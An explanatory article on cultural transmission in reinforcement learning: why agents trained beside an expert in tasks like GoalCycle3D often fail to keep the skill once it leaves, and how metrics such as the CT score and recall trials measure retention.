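# Reinforcement learning agents that learn from an expert and must keep the skill after it leaves

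## Learning from an expert in the same environment

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Most agents learn alone, but some share their environment with an expert that can already earn the reward, which may be a scripted bot, a trained agent or a human. By watching the expert, a learner may pick up behaviour it would rarely find by itself. Researchers call this cultural transmission if the learner can still use the behaviour after the expert leaves. Learners often fail to keep the behaviour, and some earn high scores beside an expert but almost nothing without one. Because the learner is usually meant to manage alone later, researchers have tried to work out why the skill disappears and how to train agents that keep it.

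### States, rewards and episodes

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the standard picture of reinforcement learning as a loop. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and chooses an action. The environment then returns a numerical reward and a new state, and the loop repeats. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn what it receives into an action. In most work on learning from experts, the policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights. Training adjusts these weights so that actions that led to more reward become more probable. An episode is one run of a task from start to reset, and training takes a great many episodes.

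An agent often can't observe everything relevant to its decision. The simplest theory assumes that the state contains all of it, so the agent doesn't need to remember its past. But a robot may see only part of the room, and a card player sees only one hand. Under such partial observation the past matters, because something the agent saw a minute ago may determine what it should do now. In principle, the agent should then keep a belief state, which is a probability for each way the hidden part of the world might be. An exact belief state would be enough for optimal action, but *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the exact computation as wildly intractable. Practical agents instead use a recurrent network, usually an LSTM (long short-term memory), which carries an internal state from each step to the next and learns through training what to retain in it.

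Partial observation also makes another agent worth watching. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), a preprint from Google DeepMind, gives a short proof for an agent that observes everything, stores a separate value for every state in a table, and receives a reward that does not depend on what the expert does. The state alone determines this agent's best action, so the expert's behaviour adds no information, and no amount of training will make the agent attend to it. Cultural transmission can only arise where the expert's movements reveal something that the learner's own observations lack.

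### Watching an agent that is not teaching

*Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (Borsa, Munos and colleagues, 2017) studies one of the simplest cases. Two agents share a pair of rooms with a goal in one of eight corners. The expert always sees the goal. In one version of the task the learner does not, and its best strategy alone would be to visit all eight corners by the shortest route. The learner earns reward only for reaching the goal, not for staying near the expert or copying it, and the expert does not try to help.

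In the mathematics of this setting the expert is simply part of the environment. Borsa and colleagues split the state into a part *s_c* that the learner controls and a part *s_¬c* that it does not, which includes the expert. With *a* for the learner's action, the probability of the next state is a product:

P(s_c′ | s_c, a) · P^{π_e}(s_¬c′ | s_¬c)

The left factor depends on the learner's actions. The right factor depends on the expert's policy π_e and not on what the learner does. The learner therefore cannot influence the expert, but it can choose whether to use what it observes of the expert. Because it can always ignore the expert, its best policy with the expert in view is at least as good as its best policy without, though training may not find that policy.

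To learn from the expert, the agent has to connect its own reward with the expert's movements. Early in training, it moves more or less at random. In some episodes it happens to be near the expert when reward arrives, and training then makes whatever it did slightly more likely, including approaching the expert. Over many episodes, this can grow into following, where the agent earns reward by staying with a visible expert. Following is easier than finding the goal because the agent only has to solve the local problem of staying close. Copying the expert's individual actions is harder because the agent never receives them. It has to infer each action from its effect by comparing at least two successive views of the expert, so it needs either memory or an observation that covers several time steps.

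Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, kept these restrictions, but their experts are only better at the task and see no more of the environment than the novices do. Learners and experts train independently, share no weights or reward, and cannot inspect one another's actions or observations. This setting is harder for the learner. Ndousse and colleagues point out that Borsa's learners outdid solitary ones only when the expert used information that the learners lacked.

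### How this differs from imitation learning and distillation

The better-known way to learn from an expert starts from a dataset. In imitation learning, as Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define it, the expert supplies records of its behaviour and the agent uses them to approximate the expert's policy. The records typically consist of pairs (s_i, a_i), a state and the action the expert took in it. Training then minimises

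L(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(a_i | s_i)

where θ stands for the network's weights and π_θ(a_i | s_i) for the probability that the network gives to the expert's action. The loss falls as the network assigns more probability to what the expert did. Reward appears nowhere in the formula.

A known weakness of this method is that the trained agent inevitably strays a little from the expert's path, reaches states that the records do not cover, makes larger errors there and strays further. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) adds that such an agent has never seen the consequences of any action except the expert's, which limits its ability to recover. Ndousse and colleagues trained agents this way as a comparison and moved them to three unfamiliar environments. In all three, the agents scored below the experts they had copied.

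Some imitation learning methods, like learning in a shared environment, do not need the expert's actions. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe a growing family of methods that use only the sequence of states the expert passed through. The two approaches differ more deeply in what training favours. Imitation learning favours matching the expert more closely, whether or not the match earns any reward. A reinforcement learner beside an expert is trained to increase its own reward, so it can learn to stop following the expert if following earns little reward, or to do something better if it finds it.

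Policy distillation requires even closer access to the expert, which is itself a neural network. The learner trains to reproduce the network's complete output, which it cannot get by watching the expert act. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis give the example of a car at a crossroads. An imitation learner would receive the label "turn right", while a distilled learner would receive the probabilities the expert network assigned to each direction, such as 80 per cent and 20 per cent, and try to match both.

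The two approaches also differ in when the agent learns from the expert. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, the published version of the DeepMind preprint, observe that in imitation learning and distillation, the agent acquires the expert's skill through training itself. Once training ends, the agent has whatever the expert's data contained, and a new task requires new data and more training. Their own agent learns after training, within a single encounter with an expert in an unfamiliar task. They also call this imitation, in the psychologist's sense of one individual copying another on sight, so the word can refer to either procedure.

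### Weights and memory

An agent with a recurrent network can still learn after training ends, because it can keep what it has learned in the network's internal state as well as in its weights. The weights change slowly, over many training episodes, and persist. The internal state changes at every step of an episode while the weights stay fixed.

*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) describes training a recurrent network by reinforcement learning on many related tasks, with information about its own rewards among its inputs. After enough training, the network can learn a new task through fast changes in its internal state. It explores and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives, while its weights stay fixed. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the training of the weights the outer loop and the learning within the network's internal state the inner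 loop. More recent work often uses the term "in-context reinforcement learning", which *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies to agents that solve new tasks by conditioning on their history of actions and observations.

"After the expert leaves" can mean two things, one of which is "in later episodes". *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026) studies this case in a small grid world. Agents first learn from their own experience combined with observation of an expert, then go through a test phase with only their own experience. They therefore have to retain what they learned from the expert after the episode in which they observed it ends. A neural network whose memory resets between episodes has to store that learning in its weights.

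The phrase can also mean *later in the same episode*. The expert demonstrates a behaviour and disappears, and the agent must continue immediately, with no training step in between. The agent must therefore hold the demonstration in its memory. Reproducing the expert's rewarded behaviour under these conditions is called recall.

An agent that has repeatedly solved the same maze beside an expert may have the route stored in its weights but still be unable to remember a new route for ten seconds. *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (2024) uses terms from psychology to distinguish these two kinds of memory. Procedural memory holds skills reused across tasks, while declarative memory holds particular past observations from the current environment. The paper argues that many others conflate the two.

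Experiments differ in when they reset the agent's memory. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that RL², an early method with an outer and an inner loop, keeps the memory through several episodes of one task and resets it only when the task changes. Bhoopchand and colleagues reset it at the start of every 1,800-step episode.

### GoalCycle and GoalCycle3D

Much of the evidence on retention comes from two versions of one task. The original, GoalCycle, is a grid world by Ndousse and colleagues. At the start of each episode, a few goal tiles and some obstacles appear in new random positions on a 13 × 13 board. The agent sees only a 7 × 7 window. It earns reward by repeatedly visiting the goals in a particular cyclic order, but the goals look identical and nothing on the board shows the order. The first goal it reaches always gives +1. Each later visit gives +1 if the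 goal is next in the order and −1.5 if it is not.

The experts in GoalCycle are trained agents that have to discover the order by trial and error in every episode. Each agent's colour shifts from red towards blue as it collects reward and jumps back to red after a penalty, so an observer can tell which agents have been doing well and which have just made a mistake. Ndousse and colleagues included this colour cue as a stand-in for prestige, which humans and some animals use to choose whom to learn from.

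GoalCycle3D, by Bhoopchand and colleagues, moves the task into a simulated three-dimensional landscape with bumpy ground and obstacles, some of which the agent must walk round and others jump over or crouch under. The square worlds measure between 16 and 37 metres on a side, and the goals are coloured spheres. A random draw fixes their positions and their order at the start of each episode. The scoring differs from the grid world's in three respects:

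- A wrong goal costs 1 point instead of 1.5, and the agent then continues as if that goal had been its first.
- Re-entering the goal it has just left gives 0.
- The drawn order and its exact reverse both pay, which later allows a test of whether an agent copies the direction it was shown.

Because the order changes with every episode, storing a particular order in the weights is not useful. The weights can instead hold a procedure, such as watching the expert, remembering the sequence and repeating it, while the sequence itself has to go into memory. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024) notes that in the grid version, an agent that has the sequence need only repeat the same cycle until the episode ends. This makes the task narrow but useful for testing whether the agent keeps the skill, since a fall in score after the expert leaves is hard to attribute to anything new in the task.

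The agent in GoalCycle3D senses its surroundings by simulated LIDAR, which measures distance along rays. According to the supplement to *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission*, a grid of 14 × 14 rays covers all directions. Each ray detects the type of the first thing it hits (an upright obstacle, a flat one, a goal sphere, an avatar or the ground), its distance and, for goals only, its colour. The rays reach the edge of even the largest world unless obstacles or spheres block them. Avatars have no colour in these readings to show how well they are doing. The network's only other input is the reward from the previous step. Because the LIDAR readings don't distinguish a correct sphere from a wrong one, this reward is the agent's only direct evidence about a choice it has just made. A separate sensor measures the relative position of the nearest other player, but this is used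 only as a target for an extra prediction task during training, not as an input to the network.

The expert in most GoalCycle3D experiments is a scripted bot. Unlike the learner, it receives the correct order of the spheres directly and uses the game engine's own route-finding to move between them. It plays imperfectly because it heads for the centre of each sphere, although touching the edge would be enough, and handles obstacles with a simple rule of thumb. A learner that knows the order can therefore in principle beat it.

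### What it costs to find the order alone

A cycle has no beginning, so one can fix any goal as the starting point and arrange the other *n* − 1 behind it. This gives (*n* − 1)! distinct orders. Two of them pay in GoalCycle3D, and an agent that picks an order blindly is right with probability 2/(*n* − 1)!. With three goals the formula gives 1, meaning that every order pays and there is nothing to find out; Bhoopchand and colleagues use at least four. (Three goals do pose a problem in the original grid world, where just one of the two directions is correct.)

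We can see how the penalty affects an agent that is still learning by considering one that chooses each next goal at random from the others. After its first goal, two of the remaining *n* − 1 goals give a reward, because either neighbour in the cycle is acceptable. Reaching one of them fixes the direction, and from then on only one of *n* − 1 gives a reward. With five goals, the agent has a 50 per cent chance of choosing correctly before the direction is fixed and a 25 per cent chance afterwards. A mistake returns it to the 50 per cent chance. Over a long run, the agent makes 60 per cent of its choices at the better odds and 40 per cent at the worse, and loses a fifth of a point per goal on average.

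| Goals | Distinct orders | Chance of guessing a paying order | Average reward per goal entered at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 5 | 24 | 1/12 | −0.20 |
| 6 | 120 | 1/60 | −0.33 |

These averages count a step back to the previous goal as a mistake, which is consistent with scores in the supplement. In a five-goal game, a bot that moved back and forth between two neighbouring goals averaged 1.2 points, and one that cycled through all five averaged 23.5.

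For a player with a good memory, the penalty for a wrong move matters little. With four goals and rewards in both directions, only three circuits are possible. If the player loses a point going from A to B, then B must lie opposite A, which settles the circuit. If the move is rewarded, two circuits remain, and the next move decides between them. The player therefore learns the whole order with at most one mistake, in a game where a bot that completes the cycle averages about 20 points.

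An untrained agent has no such memory. It would have to learn to try a sphere, remember the reward and use it to rule out orders, and until it can do most of this, touching spheres earns it zero or less on average. Training therefore teaches it to avoid the experience it needs. Bhoopchand and colleagues saw this in five-goal worlds, where an agent trained without an expert learned to avoid all the spheres, even though the first one would have earned it a point without risk. In the grid world, choosing at random between the two goals that remain after the first loses a quarter of a point on average, and every solitary agent learned to touch one goal and stop, for a total of 1. Ndousse and colleagues could not train their experts at the full penalty from the start either, so they began with a low penalty and raised it in stages. When they removed the penalty, the learners had no incentive to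 learn from the experts and ended up playing much as the experts did.

When an expert goes round the cycle correctly, its path shows the order of the spheres, so the learner doesn't have to guess. A learner that follows close behind collects +1 at sphere after sphere without having to memorize the order.

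## Why a follower fails when the expert leaves

The environment rewards a learner for reaching the right sphere, regardless of how it knew where to go. A policy that tracks the expert can therefore earn the same score as one that has memorized the order. Training tends to produce the tracking policy because of how reward changes the weights.

### How reward produces following

Ndousse and colleagues write the update for one common family of methods, policy gradients, as

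∇J(θ) = Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) · R_t

Here J is the policy's expected reward, and R_t is the reward the agent collects after step t. Each term changes the probability of the action at step t in proportion to R_t, so an action becomes more probable if reward followed it and less probable if penalties did. If the agent collects no rewards or penalties in an episode, every term is zero and the weights don't change, no matter how instructive the expert's behaviour was. Ndousse and colleagues give the example of an expert that fetches a key and opens a door on the way to a goal. A novice that sees this but earns no reward in the episode learns nothing from it. Methods that estimate the value of each action have a similar problem, because a long run of zero rewards drives all the estimates to zero, including those for a state the expert has just revealed.

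Following therefore has to begin with a lucky reward near the expert. Once a learner in GoalCycle3D follows the expert, the expert's current position largely determines where the learner goes. Keeping a record of earlier spheres in its internal state would not change its actions or R_t, so on average the updates do nothing to build such a record.

Suppose an agent earns 20 points for an episode of correct play. A follower earns nothing without the expert. A second agent follows equally well but also remembers the order once it has seen it. Neither can find the order by itself.

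| Expert visible | Follower | Agent that remembers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole episode | 20 | 20 |
| First half only | 10 | 20 |
| Second half only | 10 | 10 |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

Hiding the expert for half of the episode rewards memory only if the demonstration comes first. In the other three cases the two agents score the same, so training does not favor the one that remembers. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* describes a fully dependent agent as scoring about as much as the expert when the expert stays throughout, half as much when the expert leaves halfway, and almost nothing when alone.

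The incentive to remember also depends on how often the expert leaves. If the expert disappears halfway through one training episode in ten, the follower averages 19 points and the agent that remembers averages 20. Random differences between episodes could easily hide a one-point gap for a long time.

In the real game, an agent that knew the order could earn slightly more than one that only followed the expert, because the expert was an imperfect scripted bot. This advantage was evidently too small or too hard to discover, since DeepMind's agents that trained with an expert that was always present could not continue without it.

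### Four causes of failure

An agent can score poorly after the expert leaves for at least four reasons. It may have had no incentive to store the demonstration, as in the illustration. It may have stored the expert's path without inferring the rule behind it. Its memory may be too short to hold what it saw. Or it may never have acted with the expert absent.

A lack of incentive seems to explain what Borsa and colleagues saw in their mazes. Their agents learned to find the expert, get as close as possible and follow it to the goal. They could do this even in an unfamiliar nine-room maze, reaching goals they had never seen. But when the researchers removed the expert from a maze that an agent had already crossed many times, the agent went only to goals it could see from where it stood. Otherwise it stayed in its starting room, waiting for the expert to appear. Borsa and colleagues' explanation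 is that the agent had not retained the layout because it had never needed to. The layout did not change between episodes, so training could have stored it in the weights. An expert that is always present can thus remove the incentive for lasting knowledge as well as for memory within an episode.

An agent that stores something may still store the wrong thing. Borsa and colleagues distinguish between copying an expert's actions, which requires seeing the expert, and using its movements to identify the task. They write the second as t = g(s_¬c), where t identifies the task and s_¬c is the part of the state that the learner doesn't control, including the expert. Once the learner has t, it can use the best policy for that task, π*_t(a | s_c), which depends only on the part of the state it controls. It then no longer needs to see the expert, but it must still remember t.

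In GoalCycle3D, an agent could continue after the expert leaves by remembering either the order of the spheres or the expert's route over the ground, because the spheres stay in place until the episode ends. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* acknowledges that its tests cannot show which of the two its agent has learned, and suggests moving the spheres when the expert disappears while keeping their order the same. An agent that had memorized only the route would then head for the old locations.

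In the original grid world, the expert's path differs more from the rule because the expert makes mistakes while working out the order. Ndousse and colleagues' learners waited until the expert had finished before following it. An agent that stored the whole path would also store the mistakes, and DeepMind's agent does repeat a wrong order if the expert demonstrates one.

Memory length matters even if the agent has an incentive to remember and has identified the rule. DeepMind's agent has an LSTM with 512 units, and training unrolls it for 800 steps, so each update traces how the agent's memory affects later rewards only within that window. An episode lasts 1,800 steps, so no single update connects what the expert does at the beginning with a reward near the end.

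This limit is less severe than it sounds. An agent that keeps visiting the spheres in the correct order repeats that order every lap, so its own rewarded path can refresh its memory, and it may only need to remember one lap at a time. Ndousse and colleagues trained on stretches of just 16 steps, each starting from a saved internal state, and their experts still learned to work out an order over much longer periods. But a lap takes longer in a larger world, and the DeepMind agent's score gradually fell as the worlds grew. The team suggests that larger worlds may require a longer unroll, a larger memory and more training. None of these would help an agent that had no reason to use its memory.

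Lack of experience is harder to isolate as a cause. In Borsa and colleagues' experiment, the agent that waited in its starting room had no reason to learn the maze, but it had also had no practice there alone, so either could explain its failure. Ndousse and colleagues' results show more clearly that experience matters. One of their agents could at first solve the task alone but lost this ability as it continued to train beside experts. By the end, it followed experts when they were present and avoided exploring when they were not. Bhoopchand and colleagues remark in their supplement that an agent should in practice be able to benefit from others without getting worse alone. The best policy can do this, but training only with experts doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn it.

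### How this differs from distribution shift

Imitation learners tend to stray into states that their data do not cover, a problem called distribution shift or covariate shift. According to *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), a single mistake can start it. An imitator that makes a mistake on one step in a hundred has about a 37 per cent chance of completing a hundred steps without a mistake.

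A follower also experiences a shift, since the expert is present throughout training and absent afterwards. The expert's departure suddenly changes what the follower observes, even if the follower has made no mistakes. In other respects, the follower is better prepared than the imitator, because it has trained on its own actions and experienced their consequences. If it falls behind a visible expert, it has probably learned to catch up.

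The remedies therefore differ too. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* mentions a method for imitators called on-policy expert correction, in which the agent acts for itself and the expert corrects it in the states it reaches. A follower would need to practise without the expert, and the environment's reward could then correct it. But if the order of the spheres changes every episode, even a follower used to acting alone can't work out the new order from practice alone.

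### Why the expert must reveal something hidden

An agent has to attend to the expert before it can remember anything the expert did. DeepMind proved that some agents will never learn to attend to the expert, assuming that the agent observes the full state, that it keeps a separate table entry for every state, and that the expert's behaviour does not affect the reward.

The team gives the argument in words, but we can check it with the standard equation for the value of an action. Let *e* be the state of the expert and *x* everything else, including the learner's own position. Then

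Q(x, e, a) = r(x, a) + γ Σ_x′ P(x′ | x, a) Σ_e′ P(e′ | x, e) max_a′ Q(x′, e′, a′)

where r is the reward, γ is a discount on future reward (at least 0 and less than 1), and primes mark the next step. Suppose that every entry in the table starts at zero and we apply the equation repeatedly. After one round, each entry equals r(x, a), which does not depend on *e*. In the next round, the maximum on the right depends only on x′, and the probabilities of the expert's next states add up to one, so *e* drops out again. The same happens in every later round. The final values, and therefore the best actions, do not depend on the expert.

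The equation also requires that the expert not change the rest of the world in ways that matter to the learner. If the expert could hold a door open, its position would affect the value of walking towards the door, even though the reward for reaching the goal stayed the same.

The proof shows that the agent gains nothing in the end by conditioning its actions on the expert. The agent can still follow the expert without loss when two actions are equally good. The proof also doesn't cover how the agent finds the best actions, and an expert could be very helpful with that.

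Price and Boutilier (2011), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation*, use an expert in this way, in environments that the learner observes fully. Their learner sees the expert move between states, but not the actions it takes, and uses these transitions to improve its model of the environment and its estimates of value. If the expert passes through a region the learner has never visited, the learner can find out that a route exists there and whether it leads anywhere valuable, and explore accordingly. Price and Boutilier report that this can speed up learning dramatically in some cases.

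Price and Boutilier designed their algorithm to use the expert's transitions as data. The learner keeps its improved model and values after the expert leaves, so this would count as cultural transmission by the usual definition. The claim in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* that reinforcement learning cannot produce cultural transmission in such settings is therefore too broad, unless it refers only to learners that update from their own actions and rewards. Price and Boutilier do make strong assumptions, though. The learner must know the reward function and be able to map the expert's states onto its own, and the simpler version also assumes that the learner and expert have the same actions available.

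Hidden information gives even an ordinary learner a reason to watch the expert. For example, a junction may have a reward of 1 at the end of either the left or the right corridor, with equal probability. The expert can see the reward and walks towards it, but the learner cannot see it. The learner can expect 0.5 from a single choice on its own, or 1 if it follows the expert. The expert's movement is the only difference the learner can see between the two cases, so the value of going left depends on *e*.

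Borsa and colleagues observed this difference with neural networks in their two-room task, where the learner saw the whole layout from above. When the learner could also see the goal, having an expert present changed neither how quickly it learned nor how well it finally performed. When the goal was hidden, learners with and without an expert performed about equally well at first, but those with an expert then improved substantially. In the largest maze, learners without an expert sometimes failed to reach a hidden goal, while those with one could reach it almost immediately after moving up from the smaller mazes.

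DeepMind's setting also breaks the assumption of a table, because a neural network uses the same weights for many states instead of storing a separate value for each. Such a network might respond to the expert because the expert's movements are easier to interpret than the rest of the scene. This could help following emerge, but hidden information is the reason the learner can earn more reward by using the expert's behaviour than by ignoring it.

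At the junction, if the expert leaves before the learner chooses, the two situations look the same again, and the learner's expected reward returns to 0.5 unless it remembers which way the expert went. In a 1988 chapter quoted in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the psychologist B. G. Galef similarly argued that an animal following a leader makes a behaviour its own only when cues other than the leader's presence come to control it. For example, an animal that has followed another to food might later find its way by landmarks. In GoalCycle3D, the spheres can guide the agent's movements but don't show which one to visit next, so the agent has to combine what it sees with its memory of the demonstration.

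## Measuring what an agent has kept

An agent can score well beside a visible expert without remembering anything, so researchers compare its scores with the expert visible and with the expert hidden. Bhoopchand and colleagues reduce this comparison to a single number, the cultural transmission (CT) score. Quite different agents can get the same CT score, so the team also uses several other tests.

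### The CT score

To calculate the score, the researchers fix the network's weights and run the agent in three episodes of the same task. Then

CT = ½ · (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ · (A_half − A_solo)/E

where

- A_full is the agent's score when the expert is visible for the whole episode,
- A_solo is its score when the expert is hidden throughout,
- A_half is its score when the expert is visible for the first half and hidden for the second, and
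- E is the expert's own score over a whole episode.

The first term measures what the agent gains from an expert that stays, and the second measures what it gains from one that leaves halfway. Both subtract A_solo because the agent could have earned those points without the expert. Dividing by E makes different tasks comparable. In a larger world, the spheres lie further apart and even a perfect player earns less, so comparing raw scores across worlds of different sizes would be misleading.

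The table shows four idealised agents with E = 20, which is about what the scripted bot averages in a four-goal game.

| Agent | A_full | A_solo | A_half | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Pure follower | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0.75 |
| Perfect following, perfect recall | 20 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Imperfect following, equal recall | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0.75 |

For the pure follower, the first term is 0.5 and the second is 0.25. For the agent in the last row, both terms are 0.375. Both agents therefore total 0.75, even though the follower earns nothing once the expert leaves and the other agent continues exactly as before.

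A little algebra shows why this happens. Let *f* be the rate at which an agent earns points beside the expert and *r* the rate at which it earns them after the expert has left, both as fractions of the expert's own rate. If the agent earns nothing alone, then A_full = *f*E and A_half = ½(*f* + *r*)E, so

CT = (3*f* + *r*)/4

Following therefore counts three times as much as recall, and an agent can make up for poor recall by following well. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* acknowledges that the score does not distinguish well between perfect following and a mix of imperfect following and imperfect recall.

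The problem affects real results too. The preprint reports a CT score of 0.85 for MEDAL-ADR, DeepMind's best agent, on a set of four-goal test tasks, and presents this as a sign of good recall. If the agent earned nothing when the expert was never present, the score could mean either that it matched the expert while following and kept only 40 per cent of that rate after the expert left, or that it earned 85 per cent of the expert's rate throughout.

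### When the agent can manage alone

The independent agent in the table gets a CT score of 0 because the expert adds nothing to what it can already do. An agent that earns no points in any of the three episodes also gets 0. So does one that learned the task from an expert long ago and now has the skill in its weights, although many researchers want this outcome. A CT score is therefore hard to interpret without the raw scores.

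Changes in the CT score can also be misleading. In a small, empty world, Bhoopchand and colleagues saw one agent's CT score climb to nearly 1 and then fall back towards 0 while its raw score was still rising. The agent had learned to find the order by experiment and no longer needed the bot. The CT score can also rise as an agent loses skill. Ndousse and colleagues' agent that lost its ability to solve the task alone became more dependent on experts. Using the table's idealised numbers, an agent that went from independence to pure following would raise its CT score from 0 to 0.75 without earning more in any episode.

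Partial competence limits the score too. If an agent cannot beat the expert, neither A_full nor A_half can exceed E, and so

CT ≤ (E − A_solo)/E

With E = 20, an agent that earns 12 points alone can get at most 0.4, even if it learns everything it can from the expert. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (Ye, Tao and Jaques, 2025), the expert averaged 15.84 achievements and an agent without a visible expert averaged 15.44, so the ceiling was about 0.025.

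The limit matters less in GoalCycle3D, where most agents earn almost nothing alone and the best can slightly outscore the bot. The DeepMind team also uses the CT score during training to decide when to make tasks harder. It suits this purpose because it measures whether the agent still benefits from the expert.

### Scoring the time after departure

A more direct way to measure recall is to count the points the agent earns after the expert leaves. Bhoopchand and colleagues run an episode of 9,000 steps, five times as long as a training episode, and score the agent separately on each of ten consecutive 900-step trials. Nothing resets between trials, so the spheres stay where they are and the agent keeps its memory. The expert is visible in the first trial and hidden in the other nine.

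The first trial measures how well the agent follows the expert, and the later ones show how long it remembers what it learned. A pure follower's score should fall to about zero in the second trial. If an agent forgets gradually, its score should decline over several trials. The CT score would miss this decline because it covers only 900 steps without the expert. DeepMind's agent kept a good score for several trials.

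The agent's own laps can refresh its memory, so even a steady score over all nine trials would not show that it had remembered the original demonstration for 8,100 steps. The trials measure how long the behaviour lasts, which is what matters in practice, but they reveal less about the agent's memory capacity. They also require an agent that cannot find the order alone, since one that can would keep up its score without remembering anything from the expert.

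To compare many kinds of world, the team uses a simpler measure. The expert is visible for the first 900 steps of an 1,800-step episode and hidden for the rest. The normalised score is the agent's total for the episode divided by what the expert earns in 900 steps. An agent that follows the expert perfectly but remembers nothing scores 1, and one that also recalls perfectly scores 2.

In the notation above, the normalised score is *f* + *r*, so following and recall count equally. Of the two agents that share a CT score of 0.75, the pure follower gets 1 and the one that earns three-quarters of the expert's rate throughout gets 1.5. But an agent that follows perfectly and then earns half the expert's rate also gets 1.5. Because the formula does not subtract A_solo, an independent agent that found the order immediately would get 2.

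Scores below 1 are especially hard to interpret. MEDAL-ADR's normalised score fell below 1 when the terrain and obstacles were both much more difficult than in training. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* concludes that the agent could still follow almost perfectly but could not remember. That may be right, but an agent that scored at 60 per cent of the expert's rate while following and 30 per cent after the expert left would also have a normalised score below 1, at 0.9. Reporting the points from each half of the episode separately would show which had happened.

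### Tasks and demonstrators kept out of training

Points earned after the expert leaves are evidence of learning within the episode only if the agent had not already learned the solution in training. A network that has trained on the same few tasks thousands of times could have stored a route for each in its weights. It might use the expert's first moves to identify the task, then follow the stored route. If it did nothing without this cue, its CT score could be close to 1, even though it had learned every route during training.

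Bhoopchand and colleagues test their agents on probe tasks, which they picked by hand and never used to update the weights. The simpler probes are empty worlds 20 metres on a side, with four or five goals. The harder ones are 32 metres on a side and contain obstacles that the agent has to jump over or walk round. The team chose the probes to cover a range of worlds and games, not according to how well the agents did. They save copies of each agent at regular intervals during training and run every copy on the same probes, so that separate training runs can be compared.

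The probe tasks come from the same random generator as the training tasks, so the team cannot rule out repeats. The team estimates the risk for flat, empty worlds with five goals, where a repeat is most likely. Rounding the spheres' positions to 6-metre squares gives 53,130 possible layouts, and choosing five colours out of eight raises the number of combinations to about 3 million. For any one setting of the task parameters, training uses at most 50 of these combinations and evaluation uses 12, so the chance that any of the 12 matches any of the 50 is about 1 in 5,000. The estimate covers only matches at this resolution, but a network might also benefit from having trained on a similar layout. Four-goal games are a stronger test in this respect because the team's best agents never trained on them.

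The demonstrator in the probe tasks is also new to the agent. Having people play live against every saved copy of the agent would take too long, so the researchers recorded the path of a team member who played each task once, alone and knowing the correct order. They replay this recording as the expert in every test, so all agents see the same demonstration. They also turn off collisions for the replayed avatar so that the agent cannot push it off course.

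The human's path is close to the best possible but differs from the bot's. The player takes a few seconds to get oriented and doesn't follow exactly the same line on each lap. An agent that had only learned to respond to the bot's way of moving would probably do worse here. However, all the recordings come from one person, and Bhoopchand and colleagues say they cannot draw statistical conclusions about people in general. A recording also can't respond to the learner, while a live human demonstrator might, for example, wait for it to catch up.

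### The two-action test

Testing an agent on new tasks with a new demonstrator still leaves some doubt about what causes its improvement. The preprint points out that an agent might respond to the presence of another player without using any information from it. For example, it might have learned to experiment with the spheres when another player is nearby and avoid them otherwise. Such an agent could find the order itself, keep following it after the expert left and get a high CT score without learning anything from the expert's path.

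Researchers who study animals have a similar problem, because an animal that watches another may do better than one on its own without copying what it saw. *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, a review of research on pigeons, notes that the mere presence of another animal may help an observer learn, which psychologists call social facilitation. Watching another animal handle an object may also draw the observer to that object, which is called stimulus enhancement.

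The two-action test, which Dawson and Foss introduced in 1965 with budgerigars, uses a task with two solutions. Half of the subjects watch one solution and half watch the other. If only a demonstrator's presence mattered, both groups would use the two solutions in the same proportions.

Suwandschieff, Wein and colleagues (2023), in *Two-action task, testing imitative social learning in kea (Nestor notabilis)*, describe a later experiment in which budgerigars watched another bird remove a stopper from a food box by pulling it up or pushing it down. The observers preferred the method they had seen. The stoppers came in two colours, so the researchers could tell whether a bird had copied the method or had only learned which stopper to go for.

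When Suwandschieff and colleagues adapted the experiment for kea, a parrot from New Zealand, they first tested four birds that had seen no demonstration. All four pulled the stopper in every trial and never pushed it. If a kea pulled after watching another bird pull, that would not be evidence of learning, because it would probably have pulled anyway. The researchers trained their demonstrators only to push, and compared the birds that watched them with birds that had seen no demonstration.

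GoalCycle3D avoids this difficulty because the correct order and its reverse both earn reward, and on flat ground they are equally hard. The expert's direction is random during training, so the agent has no reason to prefer one. Bhoopchand and colleagues ran pairs of episodes in which the expert went round the cycle in one direction and then in the other. They counted how many of the agent's complete, correct cycles went in the direction it had seen. Over 1,000 trials, every completed cycle went in that direction.

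If the expert's presence had only made the agent active, the agent would have matched the expert's direction about half the time. Instead, the two directions always agreed, and nothing about the agent or the world can explain this because the experimenters chose the expert's direction. This is strong evidence that the expert's behaviour caused the agent's choice of direction.

The 100 per cent figure does not measure how much the agent remembers, because a pure follower, which would complete cycles only while moving behind the expert, would also get 100 per cent. Any cycles that DeepMind's agent completed after the expert left must have matched too, but we can't tell from the percentage how many there were. We need the recall trials for that, and they measure how much the agent earns alone but not whether it goes the way the expert went.

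The test also does not show how the expert influences the agent. The kea watched from behind a wire mesh and could not reach the box until the demonstrator had gone. DeepMind's agent moves around with the expert and collects rewards along the way, so it may be remembering the path it took itself. The expert would still be the cause, because it led the agent along that path, but its influence would be less direct than when an animal copies something it has only watched. Preventing the agent from moving during the demonstration would help separate these possibilities.

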